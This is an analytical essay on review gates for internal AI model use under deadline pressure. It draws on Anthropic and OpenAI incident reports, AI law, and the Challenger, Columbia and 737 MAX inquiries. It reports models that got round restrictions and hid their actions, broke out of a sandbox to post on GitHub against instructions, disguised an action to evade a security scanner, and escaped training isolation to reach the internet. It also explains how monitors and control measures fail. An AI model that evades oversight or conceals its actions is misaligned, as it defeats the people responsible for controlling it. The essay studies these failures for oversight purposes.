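Monitoring of staff use then revealed worse behaviour that the 24-hour test had missed. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. The model generally took reckless shortcuts around restrictions to finish an assigned task, and in a few cases it hid what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks and had no separate hidden aim. But the company acknowledges that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

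The worst behaviour was hard to detect partly because it was so rare. Anthropic estimates that the model broke a rule and concealed the violation in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Anthropic's standard automated audit, with 2,300 sessions, would have about a 2% chance of finding one. The gate used a larger version of the audit, and a test that tries to provoke bad behaviour should find it sooner. Even so, a team with one day could hardly match the number and variety of tasks that a whole company gives the model in a few weeks.

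The tests also differed from real work. The problems tended to arise in long sessions on networked computers, which were hard to imitate with Anthropic's automated tester. Limiting testing to a small group kept the model contained but covered fewer situations than use by the whole staff would. Anthropic also says the short testing period encouraged testers to focus on the most obvious failures.

A longer test would also have carried a risk, since engineers who had to wait six weeks for a much better coding agent might have looked for an exception. The 24-hour test was a coarse check for severe problems and could have stopped an openly hostile model. To catch subtler problems, Anthropic was relying on what it saw afterwards.

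Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one that poses the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true if people give a reliable model harder work and watch it less. Anthropic's staff used the model "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier ones. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but staff give it five times as many unsupervised tasks, they should expect two and a half times as many incidents, even though a test that measures only the rate of misbehavior per task would show an improvement.

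Anthropic thinks the gate was worth having and promised to repeat it for future models. It also plans to rehearse the checks on an earlier model snapshot and run more of them inside real coding agents. Outsiders can tell whether it keeps its promise only if it keeps reporting on the gate in its system cards.

### OpenAI withdraws a model from its staff

OpenAI had a similar experience and withdrew access to the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tested the model before giving a limited number of staff access, but monitoring showed failures that the tests had not covered.

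Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but one unreleased OpenAI model often kept looking for a way around it. In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and several record-setting entries later cited it. The leak was harmless and arguably useful, but it showed that a model can affect outsiders before any release, and that the company can't always undo the effect.

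In another case, a security scanner blocked one of the model's actions, and the model disguised the action so that the scanner would not recognise it. The existing controls checked one step at a time, but a long task may consist of thousands of steps that each look acceptable and together produce a result no user would approve.

OpenAI paused staff access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
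- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and said in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

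This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI fixed the faults it had found, but weaker evidence about new faults, because the company tested the safeguards on the same situations that had prompted them. OpenAI also did not say how long the pause lasted or how many people had used the model, so outsiders can't estimate how often it failed.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the model "a well loved system" and said that withdrawing it had slowed the company's own work, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Thezvi welcomes the decision but regrets that it should count as good news. The pause is better evidence of commitment than a written policy would be, because withdrawing a popular tool from a company's own engineers slows their work immediately. Limited access probably made the pause easier, since the model would have been much harder to switch off if every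 team had relied on it.

### A review between research and staff use

The break-in at Hugging Face happened at a still earlier stage. The model mainly responsible was an OpenAI research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's public models, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. The company had not given the model to staff for everyday work, so requiring approval before staff use would not have prevented the incident.

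OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also covers research. The fullest independent account is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before entering the next stage.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
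|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | In employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet, Slack and the company's source code | The model's alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Release | In customers' work | The same, plus investigations of suspicious users |

OpenAI regards giving staff an unreleased model as a major change in risk, because the model can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before doing so, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security limits and how easily a monitor can follow its reasoning. It also replays records of real work with Codex, its coding agent. It installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Employees who use Codex must normally let a second system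 check risky actions and send them back for approval.

The new review applies to staff use of OpenAI's most advanced models generally, not only those with Critical capability. It also has a clearer trigger than a launch does, because a model stays isolated until someone connects it to something else, and the company can require a review before anyone does. After the model passes, though, staff could still gradually give it more important work without another review.

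On 20 September, an agent in training got around its isolation through a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A separate rule stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. That rule may matter more, because most of the delay in September probably came before anyone ordered a stop.

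OpenAI also largely supervises itself. Its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The company has published the rule but not how many models have failed a review, so outsiders cannot yet tell how strict the reviews are.

### Did Anthropic miss its own deadline?

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish a discussion of certain models' risks, and critics argue that it did so late for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a 2026 forum post, examines two clauses of the policy as it stood when staff began using the model.

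Under the first clause, Anthropic must publish the discussion when it "publicly" deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. It published the discussion on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, but said in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. According to the post, Anthropic probably broke its policy, because the partners included companies that run much of the internet's infrastructure, and their access was not really internal.

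One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that members of the public can use a model, which they still could not do in April. On that reading, Anthropic published before the clause required it to. But Anthropic quoted the clause in the system card when it explained its decisions about Mythos Preview, as though the limited release had triggered it. The commenter suspected that Anthropic had drafted the passage for a general release and never corrected it. The policy does not define "public deployment", so neither reading is certain.

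The second clause, on internal use, gives Anthropic 30 days to publish after "determining" that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic published 42 days after staff use began, which would be 12 days late if it had reached this conclusion on the first day. If it reached the conclusion after 8 March, or never did, it was not late.

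Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which fits either answer. The post describes this part of the case as unclear, and I agree. Whichever answer is right, the clause has a weakness: the 30 days start only when Anthropic reaches a conclusion, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching one. A company could give a model to all its staff and postpone the assessment indefinitely without missing the 30-day deadline. If the period started on the first day of general staff use, outsiders could check whether the company had complied.

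The dispute is partly about wording, and a delay of a few weeks may have done no harm. The author worries more that a company that struggles to follow its own checklist in an easy case may do worse when the judgement is difficult and time is short. This concern seems fair, though one ambiguous case is weak evidence of a habit.

### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper examined the main laws on advanced AI as of January 2026. Legislators based much of this law on product safety, in which a company develops a product, tests it and then sells it. A model that a company's developers use in their own work before it goes on sale fits that sequence badly.

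The European Union's AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so the Act appears to cover a company that gives its staff an AI system. The Act has two research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it should end once staff use the system for real work. The other covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that a company can't use this second exemption for a model that speeds up the development of commercial products, but no court has ruled on this.

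The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, mention only placing them on the market. But one of its recitals (an introductory passage that helps explain the law) treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Staff normally use a model through a coding agent or chat program, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the rules would cover most internal models in real use.

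California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in September and December 2025, explicitly cover internal use in almost identical wording. Both require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human control, and to review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". A gate like Anthropic's would be one way to do this review. A federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further in some respects and less far in others.

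| Law or proposal | How it treats internal use | What the authorities receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Appears to cover systems that a developer puts into service for its own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed reports on models placed on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Requires a review before "extensive" internal use | Confidential summaries every quarter; most serious incidents within 15 days |
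| New York's RAISE Act | Has the same rule, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; a registration every two years |
| Federal proposal | Obliges developers to cooperate, but bans only releases that break the rules | Code, training data and model weights on request |

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules. The first is unclear scope, because neither state defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much a company relies on the results. If a tool spread through a company as fast as Claude Code did at Anthropic, the company could classify that as extensive use within a week or as a trial for months.

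The second gap is that checks happen at fixed points, while an internal model can change every day. Developers may train it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or combine it with other agents. The European code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, and the American laws let a company set its own criteria for updates. In both cases, the company decides whether a change is large enough to act on. If a model's success rate on a dangerous task rose by half a percentage point a week, no single week's change would look important, but the rate would rise by 26 points in a year.

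Quarterly reports can also arrive late. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If the Californian summaries follow calendar quarters, the one covering that date could not have been complete until the end of March, five weeks later.

The third gap is missing information. Regulators can learn about a released model from complaints, news stories and independent tests even if its developer discloses nothing, but an internal model produces none of these. California and New York receive the company's summary but not the underlying test results, which they have no independent way of checking. The federal proposal would let officials demand far more, but they would first have to know there was something to ask about. New York's register lists the companies that develop advanced models but not the models their staff are using.

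How much European regulators learn about internal models depends on the same unsettled question of what counts as placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say regulators would mainly see a company's general framework, because detailed reports are due only for models on the market. But they also argue that building a model into an internal tool counts as placing it on the market. If so, the developer would arguably have to file a detailed report on that model too.

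Employees may be the best remaining source of information about how AI companies use unreleased models internally. California requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns and protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents. The law may not protect an engineer who notices something alarming but does not work on safety. New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

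### Proposals for disclosure

Kwon and Casper propose several ways to close these gaps without choosing between them. Legislators could base the duties on what a model does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive systems and whether it has fewer safeguards than the public version. The duties would then cover a de facto production system whatever the company called it. But the regulator would still have to rely on the company's account of how staff use the model.

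A limit on the total computing power staff use to run a model would be easier to verify and harder to evade, but it would be a crude measure of risk. Thousands of employees drafting emails could reach the limit long before one agent with permission to start training runs.

Another option is to expand the confidential reports to include the test results and methods behind each summary. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets, and regulators would need secure offices and staff who understand the material. Other industries have accepted similar arrangements. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their plans for clinical trials before they test anything on people. Kwon and Casper also mention penalties, including a ban on releasing new models until a company shows that its internal use complies, which would give developers a commercial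 reason to keep good records.

OpenAI has begun some disclosure of its own. Its incident policy lets any employee propose that the company publish an account of an incident, and if people disagree about publishing, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This could reveal failures that managers would rather keep quiet, though the final decision stays inside the company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, also announced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Even restricted access could help if the assessors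 can see which models staff are using and what the monitoring has found, because outsiders otherwise learn this only when a company chooses to tell them.

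## Accident inquiries and experiments on deadlines

Spaceflight and aviation have better public records of what happens when a review conflicts with a launch date than AI does, because investigators examine fatal accidents in detail. Software researchers have also run experiments that gave some people less time than others for the same task.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint had failed in the unusually cold weather.

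NASA used the Flight Readiness Review to approve shuttle launches. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), each contractor certified its own parts in writing, and approval then passed up through three levels of NASA management. The top-level meeting took place about two weeks before launch, and managers met again the day before launch to deal with anything new.

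Shuttles had been passing launch review despite the O-ring problem for some time. From 1982 NASA classed the booster joint that the O-rings sealed as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it six times in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and the paperwork from Challenger's readiness reviews, several inches thick, did not mention the problem.

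On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard a forecast of about 26°F (−3°C) for launch time. That evening they told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, another NASA official, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice but would not launch against it.

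Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Then a senior manager told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol changed its recommendation, and NASA launched the shuttle.

Contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready. This time, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get better data on how the O-rings behaved in the cold. Even perfect data might not have been enough proof. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail that day, so a prediction that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

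When evidence is limited, the burden of proof can determine the decision. Suppose the engineers could say only that the chance of disaster was between 1% and 30%. NASA would wait if it required proof that the chance was below 1% before launching, but would launch on the same evidence if it required proof that the chance was above 50% before delaying.

Several people could have stopped the launch. Hardy said Thiokol could have done so simply by keeping to its advice. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, could have alerted the managers above him, but testified that he decided not to. The commission thought those managers would very probably have delayed the launch if they had known all the facts.

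After NASA cancelled a launch on 27 January because of high winds, Thiokol's engineers had about 19 hours between their first meeting and the next planned launch. The clearest effect of the schedule was that they had time to argue about old data but not to collect much more. It is less certain that pressure changed the managers' minds. Boisjoly thought they were under a lot of it, but Lund and the manager who had told him to change hats remembered a rational discussion.

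### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger in a book published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses her book. She called what happened at NASA "normalisation of deviance".

The designers of the space shuttle's O-rings did not expect them to erode at all. Then a shuttle came back safely with eroded O-rings. Engineers looked for the reason the flight had been safe, and found that an O-ring could still seal with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. Managers accepted some erosion as a known risk and came to expect it. After that, people could compare new damage with the damage on earlier flights instead of with the original design. The Presidential Commission describes a similar sequence, in which managers failed to recognise the fault, then failed to fix it, and finally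 treated it as an acceptable risk.

In Rasmussen's model, people may drift towards danger without noticing. Normalisation of deviance can happen openly, with an analysis and a signature at every step. People may believe throughout that they are following the rules, because the rules now include the exception.

Each safe flight also seemed to be evidence that the next would be safe. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch. If every launch had a 1% chance of disaster, roughly Feynman's estimate, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 79%. With a 3% chance of disaster, it would still be nearly 50%. Those 24 successes were therefore weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, though the people who had worked on the flights may have felt otherwise.

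### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam that could endanger the shuttle. Yet debris damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and engineers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. As more shuttles landed safely, NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

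NASA still had a formal check that applied to foam loss. If managers classified a fault as an "In-Flight Anomaly", NASA had to fix it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the tank and hit a booster. Photo analysts recommended that classification, which NASA had given to every earlier foam loss it had noticed from the same part of the tank. At a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, NASA instead assigned an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

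The answer was due on 5 December, but the next launch was planned for 10 November. Managers later postponed the due date until after Columbia's flight as well. By changing the label, they allowed two shuttles to fly before the question was answered.

Before the first of those flights, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same place. It counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew about and treated the left and right sides of the tank as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen the right side do so. That gives one loss in 122 chances, or 0.8%, which would explain the estimate. But NASA already knew of four losses from the left side in the 71 earlier flights with usable pictures, a rate of nearly 6%. The investigators found two more losses in old pictures and added Columbia's own, which raised the rate to about 10%. At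 that rate, two flights would have a 19% chance of at least one loss, compared with less than 2% on the safety office's figures.

Staff worried about the deadline of 19 February 2004, when NASA planned to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2. NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a schedule. The date was realistic when managers chose it in 2001, but by late summer 2002 delays had left them with ten flights to launch in less than 16 months. They reduced some tests and ran more tasks at the same time. NASA headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date.

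The Node 2 date affected the flights scheduled around Columbia's, although Columbia itself was not going to the space station. If the November flight had slipped beyond early December, a space station crew would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The investigators concluded that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision to fly. They found stronger evidence that the pressure existed than that it changed this decision.

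Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia accident investigation, said every manager denied that there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it (Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). The investigators believed the workers. Anyone who asks only senior staff whether deadlines affect an organisation's reviews could therefore get a confident but wrong answer.

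### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The aircraft had needed certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which granted it in 2017.

The FAA delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, who were supposed to act on its behalf. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them to the FAA. The FAA had the power to refuse certification, but some of the information that might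 have led it to do so stayed inside the company.

Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus's A320neo. Managers put countdown clocks in the conference room where the programme's leaders met, one for the aircraft's first power-up and another for its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called them "an excitement generator" but acknowledged they were also about the schedule.

A whistleblower gave the committee a November 2016 Boeing survey that more than 520 members of the certification unit had taken part in. About 39%, or some 200 people, said they had experienced undue pressure, four fifths of them more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule and the confusion of having two roles.

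Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of respondents knew how to report undue pressure and that competition never took priority over safety. The company's chief engineer said Boeing trained its managers on this and that the FAA had agreed with its response. The survey does not show how many people gave in to the pressure or what they approved as a result. It is good evidence that the job was difficult to do independently, but much weaker evidence that pressure caused the crashes. The committee also describes hurried and exhausted workers at the factory, but found no evidence that production problems contributed to either crash.

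Boeing also changed MCAS after testing it, giving the software more power over the aircraft in 2016. The company later acknowledged that it had not repeated several tests after that change. A certificate based on such tests partly describes an earlier design.

According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process in certifying the MAX, so the certification was not a bypass in the sense used here. Weak guidance had still left the FAA with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, acknowledges that the FAA had taken steps against undue pressure but questions whether it could identify the next serious risk. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that after the crashes,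 while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure.

### Hindsight

People who already know that the shuttle exploded may find the warnings clearer than managers did beforehand. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, reports the Challenger commission's conclusion that managers had failed to prevent "a predictable accident". But the engineers' evidence was mixed. Soot had leaked past the O-rings on a flight at 53°F (12°C), but also on one at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had seen more and blacker soot after the colder flight, but he had no numbers to give NASA when it asked for them.

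Inquiries also leave out the warnings that weren't followed by an accident. Suppose engineers object before 20 launches out of 100, managers always overrule them, and one of the 20 ends in disaster. Investigators would find that managers had ignored a warning, although 19 similar warnings had been false alarms. This omission casts doubt on the claim that the accident was predictable, but a 5% chance of killing seven people would still be a good reason to wait for a warmer day.

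Documents written before an accident are less vulnerable to hindsight than memories of how a meeting felt. Thiokol put its advice in writing the night before the launch, and NASA's records show that it set the foam deadline for after the next flight. Investigators can also check whether a pattern only looks meaningful in hindsight. Five of the seven known foam losses from the left side of the tank happened on Columbia's flights. The investigators concluded that this probably reflected camera coverage rather than a trend NASA had missed, since usable pictures existed for 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but only 14 of Discovery's 30.

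### Time pressure in software work

Experiments can study deadlines without starting from a failure. In 2014 Mäntylä and colleagues asked 54 people to review a list of software requirements for defects and to write test cases. In a crossover design, participants worked under time pressure on one task and without it on the other. Not everyone completed both, so the study had 97 results.

Time pressure made people get more done per hour. The group under pressure averaged 1.28 standard deviations higher than the other group on this measure when writing tests, and 0.65 higher when reviewing requirements. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person under pressure got more done per hour than about 90% of the other group at writing tests and about 74% at reviewing requirements.

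Mäntylä and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of quality. People under pressure found fewer defects, but the p-value was 0.342, so a difference at least that large would appear about one time in three even if pressure had no effect. They concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods can be useful in simple, well-structured tasks.

With about 24 people in each group for each task, the experiment could reliably detect only a large drop in quality, so the result does not show that quality stayed the same. Efficiency is also a poor measure of a review meant to stop defects from getting through. If a reviewer finds ten defects in 90 minutes without pressure and nine in an hour with it, their efficiency rises by 35%, but one more defect gets through. That might be acceptable to a company that wants more output per hour, but one that is about to rely on the product might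 care more about the missed defect.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity but lower quality of work under time pressure. The gain in productivity contradicts most of the models companies use to estimate costs, which assume that a compressed schedule increases total working hours. Both could be right, since a person can hurry through one short task, while a large team in a hurry may have to redo its work.

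Kuutila and colleagues also found that time pressure usually comes from mistaken cost estimates, and that researchers most often notice its effects during quality assurance. This makes sense if testing comes last. Suppose a team plans eight weeks to build a product and two weeks to test it. If building takes 10% longer and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose 40% of their time, even if nobody decided that testing matters less.

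### When developers take shortcuts

Austin (2001) argues in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* that tighter deadlines can sometimes improve quality. The paper models developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will harm their careers. Some take shortcuts, which managers may not see until later. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes Austin's example of a manufacturer whose developers had a deadline to install software in a new plant, where a shortcut later caused a shutdown.

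Managers often try to prevent shortcuts by adding spare time to their estimates. Austin showed that this doesn't always work. One reason is that when most people finish on time, someone who is late stands out.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that a developer who misses a deadline loses 100 points multiplied by the share of colleagues who met theirs, and one who takes a shortcut loses 30 points to guilt. A developer who has fallen behind will take a shortcut if more than 30% of colleagues met their deadlines.

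| Developers who need more time than the deadline allows | Penalty for being late if nobody takes shortcuts | What developers who fall behind do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | Take a shortcut |
| 50% | 50 | Take a shortcut |
| 80% | 20 | Finish late, with good work |

The tightest deadline could produce either the best work or the worst, depending on what developers expect of one another. In the good outcome, being late is so common that it does little harm to anyone's career. But if developers all believe that their colleagues will take shortcuts and finish on time, the penalty for being late rises to 100, and 80% of them will take shortcuts.

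NASA's experience is a reason to doubt that deadlines stop putting pressure on people once they seem impossible. Staff laughed at the countdown screensaver because they thought nobody could meet the date, yet they still felt pressure to try. That pressure goes away only if the people in charge are willing to forgive everyone who misses the deadline, and NASA's managers believed that political support for the space station depended on the date.

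### How far the findings apply to AI tools

Investigators of a shuttle or airliner accident can identify the decision to launch or certify the craft and the people who made it. The closest equivalent in AI is a major release. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly set the launch date for GPT-4o before its safety tests began, much as NASA had a date before Thiokol's engineers objected. Testers who felt that a later update to the model was slightly off had, like Boisjoly, a concern they could not quantify. The lesson about the burden of proof therefore applies well to such releases, though the stakes usually differ because a company can withdraw many AI models, while NASA could not recall a shuttle after launch.

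Boeing's experience is also relevant to AI, because AI developers do even more of their own checking than Boeing did. An AI company could ask its safety testers the same anonymous question about undue pressure that Boeing asked. Developers also often continue to train or adjust a model after testing an earlier version, which closely resembles the late change to MCAS.

Many tools never have a launch meeting. For the insurance company's claims assistant, the pressure came from a storm, and other teams started using it without needing approval. The accounts of launch decisions are little help in understanding such a case, but normalisation of deviance could still occur, because it requires only repeated use without an obvious disaster.

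This might happen faster with an AI tool. NASA took nearly five years to fly 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight, but a busy department can sort 24 claims in minutes. A longer record is better evidence if somebody checks the results. After 24 uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%, at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000, it could be no higher than about 0.03%. But unlike a shuttle failure, a claim in the wrong queue may go unnoticed because it looks like any other claim. If nobody checks, there may be no complaints in 10,000 uses only because customers don't know why their payments are late.

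The software experiments apply best to simple checks, such as comparing an AI-written summary with the original document. They apply less well to searching for a fault that nobody has thought of, or to a reviewer whose manager has already announced the launch. A more relevant experiment would give reviewers AI-written documents with planted mistakes and vary the time allowed for review. Half the reviewers would have to show that a document was safe to use, and the other half that it wasn't. The researchers could then count how many mistakes got through, and see whether a short deadline increases that number more when reviewers have to show that a document is unsafe.

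## Which gate designs hold up against a deadline

Some review gates work in a quiet month but fail in the week before a launch. Five questions help predict which ones will still work under deadline pressure: what happens if nobody acts, who can overrule the gate, whether it is triggered by actual use or only by somebody's declaration, how long it takes, and whether exceptions are recorded.

These are typical answers for nine common designs:

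| Design | If nobody acts | Who can overrule it | What triggers it | Time it adds | Record of an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee sign-off | The tool waits, unless it already works without approval | The committee's superiors | An application | Weeks | Minutes of the meeting |
| Written ban | People use the tool | Anyone who ignores it | A report of a breach | None | None |
| Default-deny gate | The tool stays off | Whoever controls the accounts, data, money or network | An attempt to connect | Minutes to days | A change in the access settings |
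| Pilot with a user cap and an expiry date | The pilot ends | Whoever can renew it | The date or the number of users | Little at first | A renewal |
| Usage threshold | Growth stops, if the software enforces it | Whoever sets the threshold | Measured use | None until the tool spreads | A changed threshold |
| Fast approval plus a substitute | Staff use the substitute | The head of the review team | An application | Days | A list of approvals |
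| Independent veto | The launch waits | A named senior person | A planned launch | Days to months | A written decision to overrule |
| Tested fallback | The old version stays in use | Whoever can retire the old version | A failed review or a fault | None, if it is ready | The decision to retire it |
| Staged release | The release stays at its present stage | The launch team | Measured faults | Days to weeks | A skipped stage in the release log |

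The first question matters most near a deadline, because busy people neglect whatever they can. If a ban depends on somebody noticing a breach, the tool comes into use when nobody is checking, whereas a tool that needs a new account stays out of use until somebody creates one.

Company cases and accident inquiries usually cover only one gate, so they can show how a design failed but rarely whether another would have held up under the same deadline.

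### Gates that wait for an application

A committee usually receives a form from the team that wants the tool, asks specialists for comments, then meets to approve the tool, refuse it or attach conditions. The meeting schedule alone can make this process too slow. If the committee meets every four weeks and applications arrive at random, applicants wait an average of two weeks just for the meeting. Half wait longer than two weeks, the longest delay that the makers of the claims assistant would accept.

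Under pressure, a committee may give approval with conditions that nobody enforces, as JPMorgan did with its risk model. Or it may change what people have to prove, as happened before Challenger's last flight. In both cases people had discussed the real weakness, but discussing it was not enough. A committee could agree beforehand which test results would stop a launch, and make its approval expire after, say, 60 days if the team has not met the conditions.

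INFORMS recommends allowing only three states (prototype, pilot and production), with a checklist for moving from one to the next. To advance, a team needs evidence of value from real users and a completed risk review. This would make a committee's decision easier to audit, though the article gives no results from companies that tried it. The checklist also doesn't affect a team that is content to keep its tool in pilot.

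A written ban takes effect immediately and takes almost no effort to issue. Honest staff learn what the rule is, but staff can still access the tool, and employers rarely carry out the penalties they threaten.

Fast approval gives staff less reason to bypass review. Staff answer a few questions about the tool's data and the decisions it will affect. A reviewer approves low-risk tools within days, sends the rest for a full review, and offers an approved substitute in the meantime. By the queue formula, a team that can complete 10 reviews a week and receives 9.5 requests has a mean wait of two weeks. Moving two requests a week to a separate fast track could cut that to two working days. The gain would be smaller if those two requests would have taken little time to review anyway.

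Applicants with a deadline soon learn which answers count as low-risk. If a tool sorts insurance claims, they might say it summarises documents, which is partly true. A company could check one in ten fast approvals a month later to see whether people use the tools as described. Metro North Health's assessments typically take five days, which suggests that quick reviews are feasible but doesn't show whether they reduce hidden use.

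### Gates that keep the tool off

Under a default-deny gate, a tool can't reach the data, money or users it needs until somebody lets it. A company can build one in several places:

- **Credentials:** no program may run unattended on an employee's personal account, so each tool needs its own.
- **Data:** experimenters get invented or old records, and need permission to use live ones.
- **Spending:** a project's budget for AI services is zero until a manager raises it.
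- **Network:** office computers can connect only to AI services on an approved list.

In one gate design, a team asks for access to a connection its tool needs, a reviewer checks the purpose, and an administrator opens the connection for a fixed period. Nobody has to catch the team breaking a rule, because the tool doesn't work without access. The administrator then faces the deadline pressure, and may get a call from an executive the night before a launch. Two administrators in different departments would be harder to pressure if both had to agree.

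People can also get around the gate by using access they already have or can get for free. Half the employees interviewed at the energy company had shared passwords. A spending limit would not have stopped police officers from using Clearview, because the trials were free. Amazon's coding agent worked with an engineer's permissions, which were broader than they should have been. New uses of a general-purpose chatbot are especially hard to catch, since the chatbot may have passed every gate before anyone thought of them.

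Anthropic's 24-hour gate suggests that a company can keep even a popular kind of tool from its staff for a short time. An agent in OpenAI's isolated training systems reached the internet through a gap in the network settings, which shows how such gates can fail. Both companies employ many security specialists, so an ordinary employer should expect more gaps.

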